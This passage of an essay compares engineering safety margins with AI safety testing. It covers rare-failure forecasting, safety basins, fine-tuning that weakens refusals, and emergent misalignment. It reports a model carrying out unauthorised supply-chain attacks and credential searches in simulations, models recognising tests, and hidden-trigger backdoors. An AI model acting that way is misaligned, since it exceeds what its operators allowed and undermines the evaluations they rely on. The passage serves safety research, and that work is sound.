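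Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to flight-control programs. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

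Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which updates an initial belief as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting another t hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should give it an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting another million. An observer may have good reasons to start out more optimistic, but if the test is a thousand times too short, the final belief is practically the same as the initial one.

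Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six programs and found that removing the last fault that needed to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

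Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli recount how Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than the assumption predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who have never met tend to make mistakes on the same ones. A developer who uses one language model to check another faces the same problem if the same requests are difficult for both.

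Computers have since become much faster, so longer tests are now practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and stand by its basic message. They note that once the test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers are correct. This applies directly to language models, which often produce too many answers for people to read. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the bound after n clean tests is 6/n instead of 3/n. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

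### A billion queries a day

If a developer sends a language model 3,000 test requests and finds no failures, the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million failures daily.

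The true rate may be much lower. If it is one in a million, the model has a 99.7 percent chance of passing a test of 3,000 requests, yet fails 1,000 times a day in use. The developer would need 3 million clean tests to show that the rate is no higher than that, and 3 billion, as many queries as the public sends in three days, to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

These figures assume that the test requests resemble real traffic. If all the test requests were harmful and only 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, the billion daily queries contain 100,000 such requests, and the bound allows up to 100 failures a day. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the requests it covers, just as a probability of collapse is incomplete without a period of time.

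### What varies when every copy is the same

Rods made to the same drawing differ in strength, and F_R in the interference integral describes this variation. Copies of a language model have identical weights, so they do not differ in strength. The variation comes from the prompt, the random choice of words in the answer, and the setting, such as the tools and instructions a company gives the model. Butler and Finelli describe ordinary software similarly. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, and its failures look random only because the inputs arrive at random.

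For a fixed setting, this corresponds to a loading roughness of 1, where all rods are equally strong. Early loads have no weak copies to eliminate, so a model's daily risk stays constant as long as its weights and traffic don't change.

Identical copies make testing easier, since a test of one is a test of all, but they also share every weakness. A prompt that gets past one copy's safety training is likely to work on every other copy in the same setting, whereas a batch of poor steel affects only the walkways that contain it.

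### How close a prompt comes to failure

Engineers learn more from measuring how far a rod stretches than from noting that it did not break. For language models, a prompt's elicitation probability is a similar measurement. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts a model nearly always refuses still have a small elicitation probability, and they used the largest of these probabilities to predict what would happen with many more prompts.

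Their method has five steps:

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p. The tester can sample many answers and count the bad ones, or calculate directly how likely the model is to produce one particular bad answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
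5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Read off the score and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The result estimates the elicitation probability, p, of the worst query among n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 percent have a p of at least 1 in a million and 0.1 percent have a p of at least 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so −ln p falls by a third when the share of queries becomes ten times smaller. If this pattern continues, p is about 0.2 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000.

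The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a given score falls exponentially in the far tail, so it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues, who call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method, give reasons to expect this shape for language models but don't prove it. A test set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight.

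They tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each subject, and the researchers used a small share of them to forecast the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were that close.

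For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to the values of −ln p for all the queries in the test. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, converted from the logarithmic errors they report.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Lognormal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | about 6 | about 4,500 |
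| Chance of at least one bad answer, with one answer per query | about 20 | about 330 |

The lognormal method repeats the mistake in Neal and colleagues' example. It fits a curve to all the data, most of which lie near the middle, and then relies on the curve's shape in the tail. It underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

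Even the better method has an average error of about 50 for the worst query, although most of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. Using only ten data points makes each forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

The last row of the table matters because a model can be unsafe in use even when no single prompt is especially likely to produce a bad answer. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is over 99 percent.

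In most of these experiments, "failure" meant one particular answer or keyword, because the researchers could calculate its probability with little compute. In a smaller test, they sampled actual answers to 10,000 queries. The forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The study covers a wider range of behaviour than an earlier one by Wu and Hilton (2024), which Jones and colleagues describe as estimating the chance of one specific single-token output on artificial prompts.

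This improves on counting failures, because a test with no failures can still yield a forecast. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating over six, and nobody can check whether the straight line holds that far out without running the billion queries.

### Users who search for weak points

The forecast assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but some users look for prompts that work and keep using them.

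The worst query in 100,000 from the example above has an elicitation probability of 1.7 percent. If 100,000 users each send a different one of the queries, only one user sends the worst one, and it probably won't elicit the behavior. An attacker who has found it can send it 100 times and has about an 80 percent chance of success. The failure rate per query is the average elicitation probability when users choose at random, but the maximum when this attacker chooses. In structural terms, the attacker's choice creates an extreme negative correlation between load and strength.

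An attacker can also write prompts unlike any in the test set, and then even the maximum is too low. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers, and they leave adaptive attackers to later research.

A developer can also search for bad prompts with automatic methods that keep changing a prompt until it works. Jones and colleagues see two possible errors in this approach. The search may find a prompt so strange that no user would ever send it, or it may miss an easy attack by trying the wrong kinds of prompts. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one gives no bound like 3/n, because the prompts it tried were not a random sample of those attackers will try.

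### New uses

Ordinary users can also invalidate a forecast by using a model in a new way. Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, and then a company connects it to customers' email accounts. The new use makes up 1 percent of the traffic and fails on 1 in 1,000 queries. The overall failure rate rises to about 11 in a million, even though 99 percent of the queries are the same as before. This is the same kind of contamination that Neal and colleagues described, with unusual queries in place of unusual specimens.

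The way a bridge is used also changes, for example when lorries become heavier. Engineers can weigh the lorries and recalculate the forces in the bridge, whereas a developer has to test the model again in its new use.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small trial release. They also propose monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities while the model is in use and updating the forecast as the traffic changes. This monitoring would reveal a gradual shift towards riskier queries, but it would help less against a new use that causes serious harm on the first day.

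### New models

When a developer replaces the model, the prompts may stay the same, but their elicitation probabilities change. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with corrections to ordinary software. A correction can introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in the corrected program except to run it for a long time without a failure.

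A newer model can do worse than older ones on some tests. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other programs rely on. A forecast based on the earlier models' rates would have been too low for Astra.

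OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. OpenAI adds that these evaluations are limited because models may recognise that they are being tested.

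Both results can be correct, since AISI and OpenAI gave the models different tasks. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's tasks and worse than earlier OpenAI models on AISI's, so no single factor would convert an older model's failure rates into Astra's. The total can also hide changes in the kind of failure. Socket reports that Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for login credentials.

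The old tests are still useful as a collection of prompts. OpenAI reran attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing to make sure that Astra resisted them. Such a rerun can show that the developer has dealt with the known weaknesses, but Astra's new weaknesses may involve requests that Sol handled safely, and nobody had a reason to put those requests in the collection.

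## Whether strength declines gradually

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and a walkway rod also changes as it rusts and as crowds repeatedly stretch it. Most of the formulas so far used a fixed strength for the rod. Engineers know that real strength declines, but the third assumption behind a safety factor is that it declines gradually, and they can usually rely on this. A rod with a factor of 2 might have a factor of 1.9 after ten years and 1.8 after twenty, which leaves plenty of time to replace it. If a small change in conditions could take the factor from 2 to below 1, engineers could hardly rely on last year's measurement.

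### Fatigue and damage sums

A steel part can carry a load once without harm and still break after carrying it a million times. This is fatigue. August Wöhler, who recommended the factor of 2 for parts in tension, studied it in railway axles, and engineers still use the kind of curve he measured. A stress-life curve gives the number of cycles N that a part survives at a stress range Δσ, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. For many metals it follows a power law over much of its length:

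N = A/Δσᵏ

If k is 3 and a part lasts 1 million cycles at 100 MPa, it lasts 125,000 cycles at 200 MPa and 8 million at 50 MPa.

Real loads vary from cycle to cycle. Engineers usually add up the damage with a rule that the American engineer Milton Miner popularised in 1945. Each group of n cycles uses up a share n/N of the part's life, and the part fails when the shares add up to 1:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

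After 400,000 cycles at 100 MPa and 50,000 at 200 MPa, D is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The part should then survive another 25,000 cycles at 200 MPa.

Miner's rule is a rough approximation that treats damage as accumulating a little at a time. It ignores the order of the loads, even though the order can affect how long a part lasts. For example, a single heavy pull can slow a crack for a while because it leaves the metal around the crack's tip in compression. Parts in tests have failed at values of D well below 1 and well above it, so designers often keep D far below 1.

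### The growth of a crack

Once a crack has formed, engineers can calculate how fast it grows. The stress intensity range ΔK measures how strongly a load concentrates at the crack's tip. For a crack through the middle of a wide plate, with half-length a, it is ΔK = Δσ√(πa). The Paris law, named after the American engineer Paul Paris, gives the growth per cycle:

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each material. With m = 3, integrating the law gives the number of cycles in which a crack grows from a₀ to a₁:

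N = 2/(C Δσ³ π^1.5) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

If C = 10⁻¹¹ (in metres and MPa√m) and the stress range is 100 MPa, a crack needs about 909,000 cycles to grow from 1 to 25 mm. The first 4 mm of growth take 628,000 cycles, and the remaining 20 mm take 281,000. The crack advances by about 1.8 nanometres per cycle at 1 mm and 125 times as fast at 25 mm.

The plate's strength declines more evenly than this acceleration suggests. A cracked plate breaks when σ√(πa) reaches the material's toughness, for example 50 MPa√m. If the steel yields at 350 MPa, the crack doesn't reduce the plate's strength until it is about 6.5 mm long, after about 690,000 cycles, because a plate with a shorter crack would yield before it broke. The breaking stress then falls linearly, because m = 3, by about 0.8 MPa every thousand cycles, and reaches 178 MPa when the crack is 25 mm long. If the highest stress in service is 100 MPa,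 the safety factor has by then fallen from 3.5 to 1.8, and the plate has roughly 100,000 cycles left.

The inputs are uncertain. If the starting crack is 2 mm instead of 1 mm, the calculated life falls from 909,000 cycles to 576,000. Doubling the stress range divides the life by eight. Errors in these inputs change how fast the strength falls, but the decline is still gradual, so engineers can plan inspection intervals around it.

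### Falling strength in the interference integral

To include the decline in a probability of failure, let a rod of initial strength r have strength r·g when g is the fraction that remains. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the fractions at successive loads, the reliability after n independent loads becomes

R_n = ∫ f_R(r) F_S(r g₁) F_S(r g₂) … F_S(r g_n) dr

With every g equal to 1, this is the earlier formula for repeated loads.

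The table shows what happens to the more reliable of the two walkway rods if all such rods lose the same fraction of their strength. Before any loss, the rod has a mean strength of 100 kN (standard deviation 10 kN) and carries a mean load of 50 kN (standard deviation 5 kN).

| Strength remaining | Safety factor on the means | β | Probability of failure under one load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.47 | 4 in a million |
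| 90% | 1.8 | 3.89 | 51 in a million |
| 80% | 1.6 | 3.18 | 0.07% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.28 | 10% |

Each loss of a tenth of the original strength multiplies the probability of failure by 10 to 15. So a steady decline in strength produces a steep rise in failures, and someone who counted only broken rods might think the steel had weakened suddenly.

### Cliff edges in engineering

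Some structures do lose most of their strength at once. A thin-walled cylinder, such as a rocket's fuel tank, can fail under compression by buckling, when its wall suddenly folds. Real cylinders have buckled at a fraction of the load that theory gives for a perfect one. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter explained why in 1945. For shallow dents in the least favourable pattern, his theory gives approximately

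(1 − λ)² = 2.5λδ

where λ is the share of the perfect cylinder's strength that remains and δ is the depth of the dents divided by the thickness of the wall. In a wall 1 mm thick, dents of 0.01 mm leave about 85 percent of the strength, dents of 0.1 mm leave 61 percent and dents of 0.5 mm leave 34 percent. An imperfection too small to see can use up a safety factor that would be ample for a rod. Designers therefore multiply the theoretical load by a "knockdown factor" based on tests of real shells.

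Temperature caused a similar surprise in the Liberty ships, about 2,700 cargo vessels that the United States built during the Second World War. Hundreds of their welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. The steel stretched before breaking in mild weather but became brittle when it was a few tens of degrees colder. A crack from the corner of a hatch could then run across the hull almost instantly, passing from plate to plate through the welds. The yield stress of steel rises slightly in the cold, so the steel would have appeared stronger in a standard pull test.

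The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear plants define a "cliff edge effect" as an abrupt change to a severely abnormal state after a small change in some condition. Designers must show that the plant has an adequate margin against such effects. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the ground around the four lowest reactors was about 10 metres above sea level. In March 2011 a tsunami rose several metres above that and disabled nearly all the emergency generators and switchboards there at once. European regulators afterwards asked plant operators to assume increasingly severe floods and earthquakes until they found the level at which each plant would lose an essential function.

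Engineers can do such a search because they know which quantity to vary. They can measure a dent, cool a steel sample or raise the assumed water level. For a language model, the closest counterpart to these quantities so far is the size of a change to the weights.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how much random change a model's refusals can withstand. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, Mistral, and Vicuna. The procedure was the same for each:

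1. Draw a random number for every weight.
2. Scale these numbers so that, in each layer of the model, the change is as large overall as the weights themselves.
3. Add α times this change to the weights, with α running from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At α = 0.1 the change is a tenth the size of the weights.
4. Send the altered model 80 harmful requests and count the answers that contain none of the usual phrases of refusal.

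Near the original weights, the attack success rate stayed low. Beyond a certain α it rose sharply, "as steep as a step function". Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. They found one in all four models and in various random directions. It was wider in the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights than in the one with 7 billion. The same shape appeared with another set of requests and when a second model replaced the phrase search as the judge.

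A model outside its basin can still work well. At α = −0.25, Llama 2 correctly added up a start-up's spending over two years and also offered guidelines for spreading computer viruses. Its answers turned into gibberish only near α = ±0.5. On exam questions in algebra, American history and foreign policy, its scores changed gradually with α, and the algebra score was highest at α = 0.2 rather than at the original weights. Peng and colleagues conclude that the basin is specific to safety.

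The paper also proposes a score for the basin, called VISAGE, which is 100 minus the percentage of attacks that succeed, averaged over the values of α. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, although both originally complied with less than 3 percent of a longer list of 520 harmful requests. The score thus distinguishes models that an ordinary test rates almost equally, much as measuring cracks can distinguish two plates that both carry their current load.

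### How scoring can produce a step

Peng and colleagues set the models to pick the most likely next word every time, so each prompt had one fixed answer, and they scored that answer as pass or fail. Together, these choices can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop.

To see how, imagine that a model decides whether to refuse with its first word, and let p be the probability that it refuses. The log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], measure how strongly it prefers refusal. They are 0 when the two options are equally likely and 5 when p is 99.3 percent. Now let this preference shrink in a straight line as the weights change:

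log-odds = 5 − 20α, so p = 1/(1 + e^(20α − 5))

If the model always chooses the more likely option, it refuses every time until α = 0.25 and never after that. Because requests differ, their starting log-odds in the table are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Change to the weights, α | Average log-odds | Refusals when the model samples its answer | Refusals when it takes the likelier option |
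|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 72% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.30 | −1 | 28% | 2% |
| 0.40 | −3 | 5% | 0% |

The last column stays flat and then drops sharply between 0.20 and 0.30, which is two steps on the grid Peng and colleagues used. Yet the preference for refusal shrinks no faster there than elsewhere. The log-odds act as the safety margin, and the test shows only whether that margin is above zero.

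This matters in practice because deployed models usually sample their answers. At α = 0.10, the pass-or-fail test shows no change, but the chance of a harmful answer has risen from less than 1 percent to 5 percent. At 0.20, about 78 of the 80 requests still pass, but a user who repeats a typical request three times has a better than even chance of getting a harmful answer. If real models behave like this, safety declines gradually within the basin, and a developer could measure the decline long before reaching the edge.

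Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found clear basins when they marked each of a model's generated answers right or wrong. The curve for the same model was smooth when they used a measure based on the probabilities it assigned to text. They also found basins for mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and they attribute the gradual decline in the earlier study to its probability-based measure. The contrast between safety and capability may therefore come from scoring the two differently.

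Even with pass-or-fail scoring, performance does not always drop abruptly. As Chen and colleagues added more random change to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the share of programming problems it solved stayed near 88 percent at first, then fell to 74, 54, 45, 11 and finally zero percent. A much smaller Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had hardly any range over which performance held steady.

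Chen and colleagues dispute that the basin is only a product of the threshold. They point out that within it, the model often words its answer differently and still gets it right, even when it always picks the likeliest word. This shows that the model doesn't just repeat the same text across the basin. But its preference for a safe answer may still change there, because a model can rephrase its refusals while becoming less likely to refuse. Measuring the log-odds of refusal for each request, at each step away from the original weights, would test this directly.

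### Random changes and directed changes

Even a perfectly flat basin would say little about fine-tuning, which pushes the weights in a particular direction instead of changing them at random.

The difference between random and directed changes is very large when a model has billions of weights. Suppose safety depends on how far the weights move in one particular direction. A random change of length L (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) in d dimensions moves the weights only about L/√d in that direction. With 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000. Chen and colleagues give the basin of Qwen2.5-7B a size of about 251. A random change of that length moves the weights only about 0.003 in any direction chosen beforehand, so a directed change of 0.003 could do as much damage as a random one of 251. Thin shells have the same weakness, since random scratches rarely match the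 pattern of dents that makes a shell buckle.

Chen and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for the worst direction. In every model they plotted, all the measured abilities had collapsed at the smallest distance on the graph. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found a milder difference between directions. They took the line from a model's weights before safety training to its weights afterwards. The model stayed safe over a long distance along this line, but safety declined sharply along the direction in which harmful examples pushed the weights. They call this a "narrow safety basin".

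Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to raise Llama 2's attack success rate on the 520 requests from 0.2 to 85 percent, and Vicuna's from 2.5 to 89 percent. Llama 2, which had the higher VISAGE score, ended up slightly safer, but two models are too few to establish that the score predicts anything, and a developer would not release either fine-tuned model. When the researchers trained on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, both models still refused nearly all requests, so the content of the examples evidently matters more than their number.

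Knowing the dangerous direction helps with defence. Yang and colleagues penalise changes that depart from the line of safety training while the model learns a new task. In their default test, where 100 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, the penalty reduced the share of harmful answers from 17.6 to 4.0 percent and left task accuracy at 84.3 percent.

### A guaranteed distance

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do, whatever its direction. It uses the theorem behind the certified radius for images, with noise on the weights instead of the pixels. Let p be the average safety score when every weight receives random noise with standard deviation σ. After fine-tuning has moved the weights a distance d, the average score under the same noise is at least

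Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, so the guaranteed score falls to 50 percent at a distance of 1.28 × 0.003, or less than 0.004. Real fine-tuning goes much further: they list distances of 0.25 and 3.1 for two runs on ordinary instructions, and 0.07 for a run on harmful requests, a kind of training that quickly destroyed refusals in their experiments. All three distances are far beyond the guaranteed region, though well within the random basin of 251.

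The two distances serve different purposes, but neither gives a usable safety factor for fine-tuning, because the larger one does not protect against directed changes and the smaller one excludes nearly everything a customer might want to do. Chen and colleagues argue that most runs can safely go beyond the guarantee because ordinary training seldom follows the worst direction, but this is a judgment about what kind of training is likely.

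Developers might be able to widen the basin. Chen and colleagues trained a small model of 127 million weights, adding random noise to the weights at every step, and it later forgot less during fine-tuning than a model trained in the usual way. They measured how well the models predicted ordinary text and did not test refusals.

### Damage from harmless training

A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 harmless examples from a public collection of instructions and answers. They chose the examples either at random, by taking those that would change the weights most, or by taking those that would change them moderately.

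| Model | Training examples | VISAGE score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| | Moderate pull | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| | Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| | Strongest pull | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| | Moderate pull | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| | Random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| | Strongest pull | 48.9 | 15.1% |

In both models, the basin shrank as the attack success rate rose. Bach and colleagues accept the earlier finding that safety collapses at the basin's edge. If that collapse came at the same point for every request, a model would refuse either nearly everything or nearly nothing, but these models failed on 5 to 18 percent of requests. That looks more like gradual wear, with the weakest refusals failing first.

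More training generally weakens a model's resistance to attack further. When Bach and colleagues trained models on four subjects in turn (general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension), the attack success rate averaged 36.7 percent over the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.2 percent for Llama 3.1. Using only examples with a moderate pull lowered these rates to 10.2 and 18.3 percent. Limiting the size of each training step helped much less, lowering Qwen's rate only to 31.2 percent.

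This resembles fatigue because loads that are harmless individually can add up to cause damage. A metallurgist can measure C and m on one sample and predict how a crack will grow in another part made of the same steel, but there is no such law for the models. The damage from 3,000 examples depended on which examples were used and differed between models, so a developer has to test again after each round of training.

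### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security holes the user had not asked for. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment.

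Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less often elsewhere. They note that the original study's 20 percent rate came from eight questions its researchers had chosen afterwards for their interesting results. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

For their own test, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, twice each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what to do after a betrayal, and another model graded the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models scored significantly lower after the insecure code in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower, and a Qwen model with 235 billion scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three others scored significantly lower in only one run.

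Consistent misalignment thus appeared only in models with more than 200 billion weights, although the basin studies found wider basins in larger models. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups of studies hardly overlap in model size. But they make it risky to assume that a large model's tolerance of random changes will protect it here.

Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction, while general knowledge held up equally well in both. But they measured safety by whether the model refused harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that emergent misalignment mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions and leaves responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. The narrower basin may therefore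 explain a loss of refusals rather than emergent misalignment.

### Whether misalignment starts suddenly

Several researchers have described the onset of misalignment as sharp. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) found an abrupt transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in a simplified set-up. They trained only a very small set of weights added to a frozen model, and the direction of the change turned suddenly. Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the process into phases. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the model's style and persona changed first and its alignment worsened last, and that the worsening in alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total change in behaviour.

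Schreiber and Goldstein plot one run in which DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment hardly changed for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then deteriorated sharply. By step 8, the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task. Across the seven runs with misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, by which point the models had also learned 93 percent of the task on average. The practical advice is to stop training early.

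Part of this delay may come from the definition of "safe", which meant not yet differing from the secure-code model by a statistically significant amount. If alignment fell steadily by 0.05 points per step and the test could detect only differences of 0.6 points or more, the model would seem safe until step 12. This could explain late onsets in runs where the decline was gradual, but not the sharp bend in the DeepSeek plot.

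Finer measurements have shown a gradual decline. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question and graded them on a continuous scale. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss, the model's remaining error on the training data, fell. The results fluctuated, and in some runs the loss dropped too quickly to show much of a curve. If each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment, a model could acquire a good deal of misalignment late in training, when its test score on the task has almost stopped improving. The late onset would then be consistent with a gradual decline.

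Rao and colleagues looked for the sharp transition directly. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and saved the weights every five steps. The model became misaligned, and the direction of training turned suddenly once, around step 200. But the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur in the later phases. The study covers one model and mainly one kind of data, so sharp transitions could still occur elsewhere, but it does show that a sudden turn is not a reliable sign of where misalignment begins. Even a reliable signal of this kind would miss behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only after a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase.

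In the same study, a surface feature of the data produced a misleading result. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to fix the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. A developer who stopped there would have released the model as fixed. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid fix largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

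## Whether failure gives warning

A gradual loss of strength is harmless only if someone notices it in time. The fourth assumption behind a safety factor is that failure gives enough warning for someone to do so. Engineers work hard to provide this warning, sometimes paying for extra material.

### Structures that sag or leak first

The walkway rod begins to stretch permanently at 70 kN and breaks at 100 kN. If it is three metres long and made of mild steel, it lengthens by about 5 mm as the load rises to 70 kN, and then by tens of centimetres before it breaks. People tend to leave a walkway once it has dropped by 20 cm. Mild steel's capacity to deform without breaking is called ductility. A cast-iron rod of the same strength would snap with almost no visible stretch.

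Concrete also fails suddenly, so designers of reinforced beams limit the amount of steel to make the bars stretch before the concrete crushes. The beam then gives warning by sagging and opening wide cracks along its underside. The American Concrete Institute's code multiplies a member's calculated strength by 0.9 if the steel stretches well before failure, but by only 0.65 for an ordinary column in which the concrete crushes first. The column therefore needs nearly 40 percent more calculated strength for the same load. Its multiplier is lower partly because it lacks this warning, and partly because concrete varies more than steel and a failed column usually brings down more of the building.

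Ductility helps only if the load stays between 70 and 100 kN for a while. If a load of 110 kN arrives all at once, the rod stretches and breaks before anyone can leave.

In a pressure vessel, the warning is a leak. A crack in the wall often grows about as fast along the surface as it does into the metal, so by the time it breaks through a wall of thickness t, its half-length is also about t. The vessel leaks instead of bursting if a crack of that size is still stable:

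σ√(πt) < K

Here σ is the stress in the wall and K is the material's toughness. With a toughness of 50 MPa√m and a wall 20 mm thick, the left side is 25 at a stress of 100 MPa, so the vessel leaks. At 250 MPa it is 63, and the vessel bursts as soon as the crack breaks through. A stronger steel allows a higher stress, but if it is no tougher, the vessel may burst without leaking first.

A leak also has to be large enough to notice. American nuclear regulators accept this argument for a pipe only if the assumed crack would leak at ten times the lowest rate the plant's instruments can detect and is at most half the critical length. They exclude pipes prone to stress corrosion, which can produce long, shallow cracks that open along their whole length at once.

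### How often to look for a crack

Most cracks in aircraft neither leak nor make the structure sag, so someone has to look for them. The plate in the crack-growth example shows how engineers decide how often to inspect. Suppose that inspectors can find its crack once the half-length reaches 5 mm, and that the plate must leave service by the time the half-length reaches 25 mm, when it still has about 100,000 load cycles left. The crack takes 281,000 cycles to grow from 5 to 25 mm. Engineers schedule inspections about every 140,000 cycles to get two chances of finding it in that time.

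If each inspection has a 90 percent chance of finding the crack, and one miss does not make another more likely, the chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.1ⁿ.

| Cycles between inspections | Inspections while the crack is detectable | Chance that all of them miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 281,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 200,000 | 1 or 2 | 6% |
| 140,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 93,000 | 3 | 0.1% |

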